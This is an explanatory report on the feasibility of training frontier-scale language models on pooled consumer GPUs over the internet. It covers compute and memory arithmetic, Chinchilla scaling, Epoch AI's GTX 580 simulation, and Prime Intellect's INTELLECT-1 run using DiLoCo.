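# Feasibility of frontier-scale training runs on pooled consumer GPUs

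## What a frontier training run needs and what a gaming card offers

Pooled training, also called decentralised training, means training a single AI model on many computers that belong to different people and exchange data over the internet. The large AI companies instead put tens of thousands of specialised chips in one building and join them with very fast cables. A few smaller companies, including Prime Intellect, Nous Research and Pluralis Research, have trained language models over the internet, though most of the well-known runs used data-centre chips rather than gaming graphics cards.

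Training runs over the internet are still small. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the growth of AI, reviewed the field in *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) and puts the largest runs between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 FLOP. (A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and FLOP/s is the number of such operations per second.) It concludes that frontier-scale training over the internet is probably feasible as engineering, but that nobody is likely to gather enough hardware for it this decade. That judgement covers any chip with an internet connection. Gaming cards are a harder case because they have less memory and slower connections, and their owners sometimes use them for games.

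### What training does

A language model is a long list of numbers, called parameters, and a fixed procedure that uses them to predict the next token in a text. A token is a word or piece of a word. During training, a program feeds the model a batch of text, compares its predictions with the actual tokens, and combines the errors into one number, the loss. The program then works backwards through the model's layers to compute each parameter's gradient, which is how much the loss would change if that parameter increased slightly. An optimiser uses the gradients to adjust every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. This whole process is one step, and a large run may take a few hundred thousand steps.

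Almost all of the arithmetic consists of multiplying parameters by the numbers that flow through the model, which makes the cost easy to count. On the way forward, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, so 2 FLOP. The way back costs about twice as much, because the program needs gradients for the parameters and also for the inputs of each layer (without those it could not carry on to the layer before). Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, added this up to 6 FLOP per parameter per token, and the derivation in *CWM* (2025), a paper on a code-writing model, follows the same steps. Hence the rule:

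training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per training token. For Chinchilla, a 2022 model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, this rule gives 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP, about 2% more than the budget of 5.76 × 10^23 its developers reported.

The rule leaves out attention, the part of the model that relates each token to earlier ones and takes more compute as the text gets longer. By the formula of Kaplan and colleagues, the omission is small for large models on ordinary texts. Attention adds about 4% to the compute for a model of 280 billion parameters that processes 8,000 tokens at a time, but would add about 50% at 100,000 tokens. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token, so their compute depends on the parameters in use, while the memory has to hold all of them.

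### Model sizes for 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP

A fixed amount of compute can go into a big model that sees little text or a small model that sees a lot. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, the paper that introduced Chinchilla, trained over 400 models of up to 16 billion parameters to find the best split. They described the loss L of a model with N parameters and D tokens as

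L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where E is the loss that would remain even for a perfect model, the term with A shrinks as the model grows, and the term with B shrinks as the data grows. To find the best N for a given compute C, substitute D = C/(6N) and set the derivative to zero. The result is αA/N^α = βB/D^β. If α and β are equal, C drops out altogether and the ratio D/N is the same at every scale. The measured exponents are close to equal, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that a ratio of 20 follows if both are about 0.35 and B is about 2.85 times A.

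A compute-optimal model, one sized to give the best quality for its training compute, is trained on roughly 20 tokens per parameter. Substituting D = 20N into C = 6ND, where C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, gives C = 120N², so N is the square root of C/120. For 10^25 FLOP, that gives about 290 billion parameters and 5.8 trillion tokens. For 10^26 FLOP, it gives about 910 billion parameters, only about three times as many, and 18 trillion tokens.

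Hoffmann and colleagues list projections close to both: 280 billion parameters and 5.9 trillion tokens at 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, and one trillion parameters and 21.2 trillion tokens at 1.27 × 10^26. The third of their three estimation methods, which fits the formula above, gave about 70 tokens per parameter, which disagreed with the other two. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed the data from one of the paper's charts, refitted it, and traced the mismatch to a fitting program that had stopped too early. Their corrected fit gives about 20, in line with the other two methods. With their constants, the optimum for 10^25 FLOP is about 310 billion parameters and 5.3 trillion tokens, and for 10^26 about 1.0 trillion and 16 trillion.

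The estimates agree well, but they are extrapolations. Chinchilla's training budget was 17 times smaller than 10^25 FLOP, and Hoffmann and colleagues saw a slight curvature in their data, which suggests that the optimal model size at large scale may be smaller than the straight-line fit predicts.

Developers often train well past the optimum of 20 tokens per parameter because a smaller model costs less to run afterwards; *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives about 1,900 for Llama 3 8B. A pool of gaming cards has even more reason to do this, since a smaller model is easier to fit in memory and to send between machines. By the corrected fit, a model a quarter of the optimal size, trained on four times the tokens, is about as good as an optimal model trained with half the compute. At 10^25 FLOP, the smaller model would have about 72 billion parameters and train on 23 trillion tokens.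 The compute-optimal sizes are therefore a fair standard for "frontier-scale", but a pool could use a considerably smaller model before the loss in quality became prohibitive.

### What the two figures mean

Both figures are legal thresholds. Article 51 of the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and therefore systemic risk, once its cumulative training compute passes 10^25 FLOP. The July 2026 consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page keeps that number and requires the Commission to amend it when technical progress makes this necessary. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, sets the threshold for "frontier models" at 10^26 operations. That count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, according to a law firm's summary, Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial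 Intelligence Act* (2025). The act's heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, as the National Law Review explains, so a volunteer pool that crossed 10^26 would probably be covered by the act but exempt from those duties.

10^25 FLOP is roughly the scale of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023 and Epoch AI estimates at 2.1 × 10^25. Epoch AI's list from about mid-2025 includes 33 models that it believes passed 10^25. Only two have estimates above 10^26: Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26, which Epoch AI labels speculative, and Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26, in which it has more confidence. Many of the other estimates are based on benchmark scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average when Epoch AI tests it on models of known compute. For Grok 4, which came later, Epoch AI's review of internet training implies something like 5 or 6 × 10^26 FLOP,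 because it places the largest models of the time, including Grok 4, about a thousand times above the largest internet runs.

These estimates date from 2025, when Epoch AI estimated that frontier training compute was growing about fivefold a year. If growth has continued at roughly that rate, a pool that reached 10^26 FLOP in late 2026 would match a large run from 2025, and one that reached 10^25 would match a large run from 2023.

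### The cards

The RTX 4090 and RTX 5090 are the strongest gaming cards of their generations. The H100 is the data-centre accelerator usually used as the unit for comparing AI hardware. The gaming cards' figures below come from NVIDIA's architecture document for the RTX 50 series. The H100 column gives the commonly quoted ratings for the SXM version, which is made for large servers. One TFLOP/s is 10^12 FLOP/s.

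| | RTX 4090 | RTX 5090 | H100 (SXM) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense 16-bit TFLOP/s | 165.2 | 209.5 | about 989 |
| "Sparse" 16-bit TFLOP/s | 330.4 | 419 | about 1,979 |
| Memory | 24 GB | 32 GB | 80 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 1,008 GB/s | 1,792 GB/s | about 3,350 GB/s |
| Link to other chips (both directions) | PCI Express Gen 4, about 64 GB/s | PCI Express Gen 5, about 128 GB/s | NVLink, 900 GB/s |
| Power | 450 W | 575 W | up to 700 W |

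Six RTX 4090s equal one H100 in raw arithmetic throughput but draw 2,700 W, compared with the H100's 700 W. The RTX 5090 is faster than the 4090 but does no more arithmetic per watt.

The ratings in the sparse row assume that half of the parameters are zero, in a fixed pattern, so that the chip can skip them. Ordinary training has no such pattern, so only the dense ratings apply. NVIDIA's product page *GeForce RTX 5090* advertises 3,352 "AI TOPS", which is the sparse rating for 4-bit arithmetic and exactly 16 times the dense 16-bit figure. The RTX 4090 has a second dense 16-bit rating, 330.3 TFLOP/s, which applies when the chip keeps its running sums in 16 bits. Training normally keeps them in 32 bits for accuracy, and the card then runs at half that speed.

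With the right rating in hand, the number of cards for a run is

cards = training compute / (rated FLOP/s × utilisation × seconds)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's rated speed that goes into useful training arithmetic. It is never close to 100%, because chips wait for memory, for data and for one another; Epoch AI assumes 30% for a large Microsoft data centre. At 30% utilisation, one RTX 4090 performs about 4.3 × 10^20 FLOP in 100 days (8.64 million seconds), so completing Chinchilla's 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP in that time would take about 1,350 cards. Using the card's sparse rating in this calculation would wrongly halve the number of cards.

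The formula gives a minimum, which is optimistic for home cards. It counts only the time a card spends working, so a card that its owner lends out for eight hours a night counts as a third of one. It also assumes that each card can hold its part of the model and receive data from the others in time.

### Why a 24 GB card holds 1.5 billion parameters

Storing a model for use takes 2 bytes per parameter at 16-bit precision. Training it takes about eight times that. Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2019), in *ZeRO*, set out the account for Adam, the standard optimiser. Adam keeps two running averages for every parameter, one of its gradient (the momentum) and one of the gradient's square (the variance), and uses them to choose the size of each nudge. Since the nudges are often too small to register in 16 bits, the optimiser also keeps a precise 32-bit copy of the parameters. Per parameter,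 the bill is:

- 2 bytes for the 16-bit parameter
- 2 bytes for its gradient
- 4 bytes for the 32-bit copy
- 4 bytes for the momentum
- 4 bytes for the variance

That makes 16 bytes, and 24 GB divided by 16 bytes is 1.5 billion parameters. An RTX 5090 gets to 2 billion.

Even this limit assumes that nothing else is in memory, but training also has to store activations, the intermediate results of the forward pass, until the backward pass needs them. For a model of 1.5 billion parameters and a batch of 32 texts of about 1,000 tokens, Rajbhandari and colleagues put the activations at about 60 GB. Checkpointing discards most of them and recomputes them later, which cuts the total to about 8 GB but requires 33% more computation. They found that ordinary training ran out of memory on a 32 GB card at 1.4 billion parameters.

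Training can use less than 16 bytes of GPU memory per parameter. Some optimisers keep coarser statistics, at some risk to the quality of training. A program can also keep part of the data in the computer's main memory, though Rajbhandari and colleagues cite work in which the transfers back and forth took up to half of the training time. Neither method saves enough memory to close the gap. At 16 bytes per parameter, a 290-billion-parameter model needs 4.6 terabytes, the memory of about 193 RTX 4090s, not counting activations. A 910-billion-parameter model needs 14.6 terabytes.

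### Sharing the work over home internet

Data parallelism trains several complete copies of the model, called replicas, on different data. The replicas regularly synchronise, which means they exchange updates to bring themselves back into agreement. In the simplest version, they average their gradients after every step and so remain identical. In each synchronisation, every participant sends nearly twice the size of the full set of gradients and receives the same amount, according to the standard cost formula in *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026).

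Communication between chips is tolerable in a data centre because the connections are fast. For its recent Blackwell generation, NVIDIA (2025) lists 800 Gbit/s for network connections and 1,800 GB/s, counting both directions, for the NVLink connections between neighbouring chips. Epoch AI puts a typical home upload speed at about 60 Mbit/s. The data-centre network is about 13,000 times faster than that, and NVLink is about 120,000 times faster in each direction.

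Over home connections, a pool of gaming cards would spend far more time uploading than computing. Suppose 100 people with RTX 4090s train a model of 1.5 billion parameters, the largest that fits on one card if we ignore activations, in batches of 1.5 million tokens, the batch size Chinchilla started with. At 30% utilisation, each card processes its 15,000 tokens in under 3 seconds, then takes 13 minutes to upload about 6 GB. At 800 Gbit/s the same transfer would take 0.06 seconds. Epoch AI calculates that a model of 671 billion parameters, trained in this naive way over home connections, would need eight days per step and 5,000 years in all.

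The obvious remedy is to synchronise less often. Epoch AI cites experiments in which replicas trained separately for up to 500 steps at a time with only a small loss of quality. At 500 steps, our 100 cards would compute for 23 minutes between 13-minute uploads, which is workable. The loss of quality grows with the number of replicas, and the extra training compute needed to make up for it is called the replica penalty. However, every participant still needs enough memory for a whole replica, which limits the model to 1.5 billion parameters, far short of 290 billion.

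Pipeline parallelism reduces the memory each node needs by dividing the model's layers among nodes, where a node is one participant's machine with one or more chips. Each node holds a group of layers, called a stage, and passes its activations to the next node. On the backward pass, gradients travel the other way. To keep all the stages busy, the program splits each batch into small pieces and sends them through the stages one after another.

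This scheme is also hard to run on gaming cards. Gopher, a 2021 model of 280 billion parameters, has 80 layers, so one layer has about 3.5 billion parameters and needs 56 GB to train, more than either gaming card holds. Each layer can be split across several cards, but that takes far more communication. When Rajbhandari and colleagues split the layers of a 40-billion-parameter model across two neighbouring servers, the chips ran at less than 5% of their peak speed. A better answer is to make the model narrower and deeper. A layer about 11,000 numbers wide has 1.5 billion parameters, and 193 such layers make 290 billion. Kaplan and colleagues found that a model's proportions have very little effect on its quality, at least in the much smaller models they tested.

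The remaining constraint is network traffic. At a width of 11,000 and 16-bit precision, a node in the middle of the chain uploads about 22 kilobytes per token in the forward pass and the same again in the backward pass. A 60 Mbit/s line can carry that for about 170 tokens per second, while the card could process about 5,500, so the card would be idle 97% of the time. This traffic can't be put off for a few hundred steps, as synchronisation can, because the next stage can't start until the activations arrive. It therefore has to be made smaller. According to Epoch AI, Pluralis Research has compressed activations by up to 100 times in training a model of 8 billion parameters. Keeping the card busy would take compression of about 33 times, so the same method would be enough if it worked as well in a model 36 times as large.

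## Epoch AI's simulation of large training runs on 2012 gaming cards

A pool of home gaming cards has two handicaps, small cards and slow connections. A real run over the internet combines their effects, but a simulation can separate them. In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained AlexNet, an image-recognition network that far outperformed earlier ones, on two GTX 580s, gaming cards with 3 GB of memory each. In *Introducing the distributed training interactive simulator*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2024) asked how large a training run that card could have supported with an unlimited budget. They simulated the cards in one cluster with fast links, so their result leaves out the effect of slow home connections.

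In Epoch AI's simulation, about 16 million gaming cards from 2012 could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in three months. That is about five times the size of GPT-4's training run. It is also at least 60 million times larger than AlexNet's, whose two cards could have done at most 1.6 × 10^18 FLOP running at full rated speed for six days. The result applies only to hardware, because the simulated model is a modern language model, which nobody in 2012 knew how to build.

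### How the model works

The simulator implements the model of distributed training from Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (2024). Its inputs are an amount of training compute and the specifications of a chip and its network. It uses scaling rules to set the language model's shape and its compute-optimal size, which is about 910 billion parameters for 10^26 FLOP. It then searches every way of dividing the work to find the smallest cluster that can finish within a set time, usually three months.

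The difficulty comes from the deadline. A language model with ten times the parameters needs 100 times the compute, and therefore 100 times as many chips to finish in the same time. The work in each step grows much more slowly, because it depends on the number of parameters and the batch size, and increasing the batch size has limited benefit. A larger batch gives a more accurate gradient, but above the critical batch size the extra accuracy barely improves the step. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that the critical batch size rises with the sixth root of training compute, so 100 times the compute allows a batch only 2.2 times as large. Each step of the larger run therefore has about 22 times the work spread over 100 times as many chips, so each chip does about a fifth as much work per step.

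A GPU works less efficiently when its share of a matrix multiplication is small. Multiplying two square matrices with n rows each takes about 2n³ FLOP but moves only about 3n² numbers to and from memory. When n is large, the memory traffic can finish during the arithmetic, but when n is small, the arithmetic finishes first and the chip sits idle until more data arrives. On an H100, the two take equal time at n of about 900. The same calculation gives about 490 for an RTX 4090 and only about 50 for a GTX 580, which does arithmetic so slowly that its memory keeps up even with small matrices.

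Traffic between chips also grows relative to the arithmetic as the cluster grows. Total traffic rises in proportion to the number of replicas in data parallelism and the number of stages in pipeline parallelism. Tensor parallelism, which divides the arithmetic of a single layer among several chips, needs an exchange after every multiplication or two, but its total traffic rises only with the square root of the number of chips that share the layer. Combining all three methods keeps traffic lowest. In a simplified version of the model, with the language model and batch held fixed, a cluster 16 times as large does best with twice the replicas, twice the stages and four times the chips per layer. Each chip does a sixteenth of the arithmetic it did before but an eighth of the communication.

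When bandwidth is limited, adding chips still speeds up training, but less than proportionally. According to Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, utilisation in this regime typically falls with the cube root or fourth root of the number of chips, so ten times the chips gives about five times the speed.

Latency is harder to get around. Every message and every multiplication takes some minimum time, however small it is, and the layers have to run in order, as do the steps. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* derives the resulting limit in a few lines. A compute-optimal model with N parameters and a batch of B tokens needs 20N/B steps. Each step passes forwards and backwards through all the layers, with two multiplications per layer each way, so the latency counts at least four times per layer. For the run to finish in time,

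N ≤ (training time × B) / (80 × layers × latency)

With a batch of 4 million tokens, 120 layers and a latency of 9 microseconds, the largest model that can be trained in three months, with any number of chips, has about 400 trillion parameters and takes about 2 × 10^31 FLOP to train.

### The simulated cluster

Erdil and Besiroglu simulate machines with eight GTX 580s each. The link speeds below are per card and count traffic in both directions, so 1 GB/s between machines means 4 Gbit/s each way.

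| | GTX 580 | H100 (SXM) |
|---|---|---|
| Rated speed | 1.58 TFLOP/s (32-bit) | about 989 TFLOP/s (16-bit) |
| Memory | 3 GB | 80 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 192 GB/s | about 3,350 GB/s |
| Link within a machine | 8 GB/s | 900 GB/s |
| Link between machines | 1 GB/s | 100 GB/s |
| Largest efficient three-month run | 10^26 FLOP | 2 × 10^28 FLOP |

Erdil and Besiroglu label some of the other inputs as guesses: 5 microseconds of network latency, 22.5 microseconds for the shortest multiplication, and a sustained speed of 85% of the card's rating. A run counts as "efficient" if it stays above 80% of the sustained speed, or about 68% of the rating. At that rate, 16.8 million cards would do 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP in three months, which fits the published figure after rounding. Real clusters do much worse, and at 30% utilisation, doing 10^26 FLOP in three months would take about 27 million cards.

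The best arrangement the simulator found has 1,024 replicas. Each replica has 32 pipeline stages, and 512 cards share the layers of each stage. The total is 16,777,216 cards.

A single replica therefore has 16,384 cards and 49 terabytes of memory. The model needs 14.6 terabytes before activations, or about 0.9 GB of each card's 3 GB, so memory doesn't limit the run. But the 512 cards that share a stage are spread across 64 machines and have to exchange results constantly over the slower links between them.

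In smaller runs, memory can still determine the number of chips. *TRANSIT* (2026) describes a training configuration for Llama 4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model from Meta, that needed about 4.3 terabytes of memory and therefore 64 H100s, and notes that chips added for their memory may add little speed. About 180 RTX 4090s would have the same amount of memory. The GTX 580 run avoids this problem only because of its size. About 4,900 cards could hold one replica, but meeting the deadline would take far more.

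At about $300 each, the cards would have cost around $5 billion, excluding the network, buildings and electricity. Erdil and Besiroglu put the chips that trained GPT-4 at about $400 million, so The Decoder's *GPT-4 could have been trained on 2012 GPUs* reported that the old hardware would cost about ten times as much, but this compares runs of different sizes. Scaled down to GPT-4's estimated compute, the same calculation gives 3.5 million cards and about $1 billion, under three times the cost of the chips actually used, though this still assumes near-ideal utilisation for the older cards.

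The full 16.8 million cards would draw about 4 GW at their rated 244 watts each. For comparison, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projects that the leading AI supercomputer of 2030 will have two million chips and need 9 GW if past trends continue.

### Why such a slow card gets so far

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that efficient scaling of dense models ends at 3 × 10^27 FLOP for the V100, a data-centre accelerator from 2017, at 3 × 10^28 for its successor, the A100, and at 2 × 10^28 for the H100. The H100's limit is lower than the older A100's because its arithmetic speed improved more than its memory and links did.

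This also explains the GTX 580's surprisingly good result. The card is over 600 times slower than an H100, but its largest efficient run is only 200 times smaller. Relative to its arithmetic speed, the simulated GTX 580 has about six times as much bandwidth between machines as the H100, so it can stay busy on a network that would leave a faster card waiting for data.

None of these limits is precise. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph stress that their simplified formulas are accurate only to within one or two orders of magnitude, and the limits depend heavily on the assumption about batch size. A study that Epoch AI cites found that the critical batch size grows faster than the baseline assumes, and using that result in the model raises the H100's limit from 2 × 10^28 to about 3 × 10^30. A similar change would raise the limit for gaming cards too. The 10^26 figure for the GTX 580 is therefore a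 rough estimate under one set of scaling rules, and no experiment near that size has tested it.

Real networks also fall short of the simulated one, in which every message takes the same few microseconds. *X-MoE* (2025) measured exchanges among chips on the Frontier supercomputer and found that latency rose sharply beyond 256 chips, probably because messages then had to cross between racks and compete with other jobs. *When Scaling Fails* (2026) also reports that throughput and stability drift from the ideal as clusters grow, for reasons beyond peak bandwidth. Good engineering can recover much of the loss. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) reports that training for the Apertus language models kept about 80% of the ideal speed-up at 4,096 chips, partly by merging many small exchanges into fewer large ones. The simulated cluster is far larger, with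 about 16.8 million cards.

### From one building to many homes

If 3 GB cards can reach 10^26 FLOP, 24 GB cards in one building probably can too, provided the network is good enough. In Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's simplified formula, when bandwidth is the bottleneck and the parameters sit in the card's main memory, the largest efficient run grows with the fourth power of the link speed between machines, so halving the speed cuts the limit by a factor of 16. For machines with eight RTX 4090s each, the formula implies that 10^26 FLOP in three months needs about 33 Gbit/s per card in each direction. This is probably too low, because the formula's limit for the GTX 580 is 15 times higher than the full simulator's. Correcting for that roughly doubles the required speed, to about 65 Gbit/s, which data-centre networks can provide.

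A home upload speed of 60 Mbit/s is 500 to 1,000 times too slow. It is 67 times slower than the simulated link between machines, and an RTX 4090 does arithmetic about 100 times as fast as a GTX 580, so an RTX 4090 on a home connection has about 7,000 times less bandwidth relative to its arithmetic speed than a GTX 580 in the simulation.

Latency would rule out this arrangement even if every home had unlimited bandwidth. A message between two homes might take 20 milliseconds, which is fairly typical within a continent. With that delay in place of 9 microseconds, the formula above limits the model to about 160 billion parameters, or 3 × 10^24 FLOP in three months. The calculation assumes that cards in different homes share the work of a single layer, as 64 machines do in the simulation. A pipeline sends messages only between stages, so latency would delay it less often.

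Both calculations also assume the replicas synchronise after every step. Synchronising less often or compressing the traffic would relax the limits, but the GTX 580 result gives no evidence of how large the replica penalty would be with a thousand replicas.

Distance is a smaller obstacle than the quality of the connection. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a hypothetical network of data centres with about 3.7 million chips, joined by 4,800 km of fibre-optic cable. At 30% utilisation, it could complete a run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP in about 100 days. But a company that builds such a network can choose its chips, lay its own cables and keep everything switched on. A volunteer pool would have a mixture of cards, and its organisers would have to guard against participants who send back wrong results. Epoch AI thinks engineering can deal with both problems.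 The GTX 580 simulation doesn't include either, because it assumes that the cards are identical and always work correctly.

The simulated cards also never fail. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph acknowledge this omission and consider failures at the million-chip scale difficult but "likely manageable". Under their batch-size rule, the 10^26 run takes about 1.7 million steps of 4.7 seconds each. If each card broke down once in ten years on average, one of the 16.8 million would fail about every 19 seconds, or every four steps. Cards in a home pool would drop out far more often. If each owner switched off their machine once a day at a random time, about 900 cards would drop out during every step, interrupting more than half of the 1,024 replicas unless spare cards could take over almost immediately.

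## INTELLECT-1: a 10-billion-parameter model trained across three continents

Prime Intellect trained the language model INTELLECT-1 in late 2024 over slow links, on machines that joined and left during the run. The simulated GTX 580 cluster had neither problem, since its links were fast and its cards never failed. Every INTELLECT-1 node was a server with eight H100s, so small cards were not a constraint.

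INTELLECT-1 has 10 billion parameters and was trained on 1 trillion tokens, which took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes a run that began with 4 servers and grew to as many as 14, or 112 H100s. Thirty companies and individuals lent the servers, which were in up to eight data centres in five countries across North America, Europe and Asia. Training took 42 days. The model uses the design of Meta's Llama 3 8B with more layers, so the novelty was in the training method.

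### How DiLoCo works

Each server held a complete replica, so the run used data parallelism. In the ordinary version, the servers would have exchanged gradients after every step, about every 23 seconds. Prime Intellect used DiLoCo instead (the name stands for Distributed Low-Communication), a method that Douillard, Feng and colleagues introduced in *DiLoCo* (2023) at Google DeepMind. One round goes like this:

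1. Every replica starts from the same parameters, θ.
2. Each replica trains alone for H steps, the inner steps, on its own share of the data. It uses AdamW, a variant of Adam, and ends with its own parameters θᵢ.
3. Each replica computes how far it has moved, θ − θᵢ. The usual name for this difference is a pseudo-gradient, because the next steps treat it like a gradient.
4. The k replicas average their differences: Δ = (1/k) × Σ(θ − θᵢ).
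5. A second optimiser, the outer one, uses Δ to update θ. Every replica copies the new θ and the next round begins.

If the outer optimiser simply subtracted Δ from θ, the result would be the plain average of the replicas. DiLoCo uses Nesterov momentum, which also carries on in the direction of earlier rounds. It keeps a running total v for each parameter and computes

v ← 0.9v + Δ

θ ← θ − 0.7(Δ + 0.9v)

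Suppose a parameter starts at 1.00 and two replicas move it to 0.90 and 0.96. The differences are 0.10 and 0.04, so their average, Δ, is 0.07, and plain averaging would give 0.93. In the first round v is also 0.07, so the outer step is 0.7 × (0.07 + 0.063) = 0.093 and the parameter ends at 0.907. If the replicas keep moving the parameter in the same direction, later steps are larger. Douillard and colleagues tried plain averaging and Adam as outer optimisers, and both did worse. INTELLECT-1 used their outer learning rate of 0.7 and momentum of 0.9.

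The replicas never exchange the momentum and variance that their inner optimisers keep. They send only the differences, once per round.

Douillard and colleagues tested DiLoCo on models of 60 to 400 million parameters. Their main experiment trained 8 replicas of a 150-million-parameter model, synchronised every 500 steps, and reached a perplexity of 15.02 (the exponential of the loss, so lower is better). Ordinary data parallelism with the same compute and number of steps reached 15.30. A third model used the same compute but smaller batches, so it took 8 times as many steps, and it reached 14.72. DiLoCo therefore saved time and traffic but used compute less efficiently than longer training on one machine would have. Adding replicas also had diminishing returns. Going from 8 replicas to 64 used 8 times as much compute but lowered the perplexity only to 14.96.

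It's hard to estimate DiLoCo's compute overhead from these numbers. A commenter on *INTELLECT-1 Release*, a forum post about the run, points out that the 8-replica runs continued from a partly trained model and that the non-distributed run stopped too early for a fair comparison at equal compute. The commenter prefers the measurement from Prime Intellect's own replication of DiLoCo, in which a 1.1-billion-parameter model trained on 4 nodes, synchronising every 125 steps, needed about 20% more compute than a single cluster to reach the same perplexity.

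### Cutting the traffic 400-fold

At 32 bits each, 10 billion gradients take 40 GB. Each server has to send nearly twice that to synchronise, so ordinary data parallelism would take about 80 GB per step, or 8,000 GB over 100 steps. INTELLECT-1 synchronised once every 100 steps, which cuts this to 80 GB, and sent each difference as an 8-bit number, which cuts it to 20 GB. This is the 400-fold reduction that Prime Intellect advertises. Compared with the 16-bit gradients that ordinary training often exchanges, the reduction is 200-fold.

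An 8-bit number has only 256 possible values. For each block of parameters, the software takes the range within six standard deviations of the mean difference and divides it into 256 equal buckets. It then sends the bucket's number in place of the difference, and the receiver fills in the average value of that bucket. The servers add up the differences at 32 bits, so the rounding happens only in transit. Prime Intellect found no effect on the loss in its tests, according to *INTELLECT–1*, its launch announcement for the run. Jaghouar and colleagues argue that differences tolerate rounding better than the parameters would. This is plausible, but they didn't train a second 10-billion-parameter model without the rounding to check.

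The servers passed data around a ring, each sending to the next, so the slowest link determined the speed. Because links could slow down suddenly for no apparent reason, a background program kept measuring them and looked for the server order that made the slowest link as fast as possible.

Jaghouar and colleagues give these timings for one round of 100 inner steps:

| Location of servers | Computation | Median synchronisation | Share of time computing | Utilisation |
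|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline without communication | 38 min | none | 100% | 43.3% |
| United States | 38 min | 103 s | 95.7% | 41.4% |
| United States and Europe | 38 min | 382 s | 85.6% | 37.1% |
| United States, Europe and Asia | 38 min | 469 s | 83.0% | 36.0% |

Epoch AI summarises the run as 38 minutes of training followed by 7 minutes of synchronisation. The 7-minute figure is fair for the intercontinental set-ups, whose median synchronisation times were 6.4 and 7.8 minutes, but it is about four times the 1.7 minutes that servers within the United States needed.

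Jaghouar and colleagues write elsewhere that global synchronisation took 10 minutes on average and that communication used only 2–10% of the training time. The average is compatible with the median of 7.8 minutes, since some exchanges took up to twice as long as the median. But the 2–10% figure can't be right for the global set-up, because 7.8 minutes in every 46 is 17% of the time and 10 minutes in every 48 is 21%. Before the run, Prime Intellect had expected synchronisation to take less than a minute.

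Sending 20 GB in 103 seconds works out to about 1.6 Gbit/s, and sending it in 469 seconds works out to about 0.34 Gbit/s. The software could handle up to 4 Gbit/s. Jaghouar and colleagues attribute part of the shortfall to the virtual private network that connected the servers, which became a bottleneck between continents.

These percentages exclude time when the whole run was stopped, which seems to have been substantial. The last phase of training began at step 74,700, about 80% of the way through, which implies a total of about 93,000 steps. At 38 minutes per 100 steps, the computation takes just under 25 days, and synchronisation adds between one and five. That leaves at least 12 of the 42 days unaccounted for. Restarts and pauses to admit new servers probably explain some of them, but Jaghouar and colleagues don't give a breakdown.

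### Servers that joined and servers that failed

Before a new server could start training, it had to download the current parameters and optimiser data from a server already in the run, which took 30 to 60 minutes. Prime Intellect tried letting the other servers continue training during the download, with the new server skipping the current round and contributing a difference of zero at the next synchronisation. This worked, but the new server's loss jumped slightly in its first steps, so the team chose to pause the whole run during each download. The delay was acceptable because new servers arrived only every few days.

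To detect failures, each server sent a signal every 2 seconds, and the software removed any server that sent none for 6 seconds. If a server failed during a synchronisation, the others repeated the exchange without it. Every server had a complete replica of the model, so a failure lost some work but no part of the model. When 4 of 12 servers dropped out together, Jaghouar and colleagues found that losing so many at once could make training unstable, and they went back to a saved copy.

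Experiments on small models also suggest that DiLoCo tolerates churn. Douillard and colleagues gave each of 8 replicas a 50% chance of missing each synchronisation, and the final perplexity was only 2.1% worse. When they changed the number of replicas during training, the model's final quality depended on the total compute and hardly on when it was available.

Computers would join a pool of home machines throughout the day, so training couldn't stop for each newcomer. Each newcomer's download would also be slow. The 32-bit parameters and Adam's two running averages take 12 bytes per parameter, or 120 GB for this model, and a participant with a 60 Mbit/s upload would need about four and a half hours to send them to one newcomer.

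### The quality of the model

Prime Intellect's *INTELLECT-1* (2024), the model's download page, lists scores for the finished model and for similar models that other companies trained conventionally. MMLU consists of four-option exam questions, so guessing scores about 25%. HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the most sensible continuation of a text, and GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems. The compute column is calculated at 6 FLOP per parameter per token.

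| Model | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | MMLU | HellaSwag | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 1 trillion | 6.0 × 10^22 | 37.5 | 72.3 | 8.1 |
| MPT-7B | 1 trillion | 4.2 × 10^22 | 26.8 | 77.4 | 8.3 |
| LLaMA-7B | 1 trillion | 4.2 × 10^22 | 35.1 | 78.2 | 9.7 |
| Falcon-7B | 1.5 trillion | 6.3 × 10^22 | 26.2 | 78.2 | 4.9 |
| LLaMA-13B | 1 trillion | 7.8 × 10^22 | 46.9 | 81.1 | 17.3 |
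| LLaMA2-7B | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10^22 | 45.3 | 78.6 | 13.5 |

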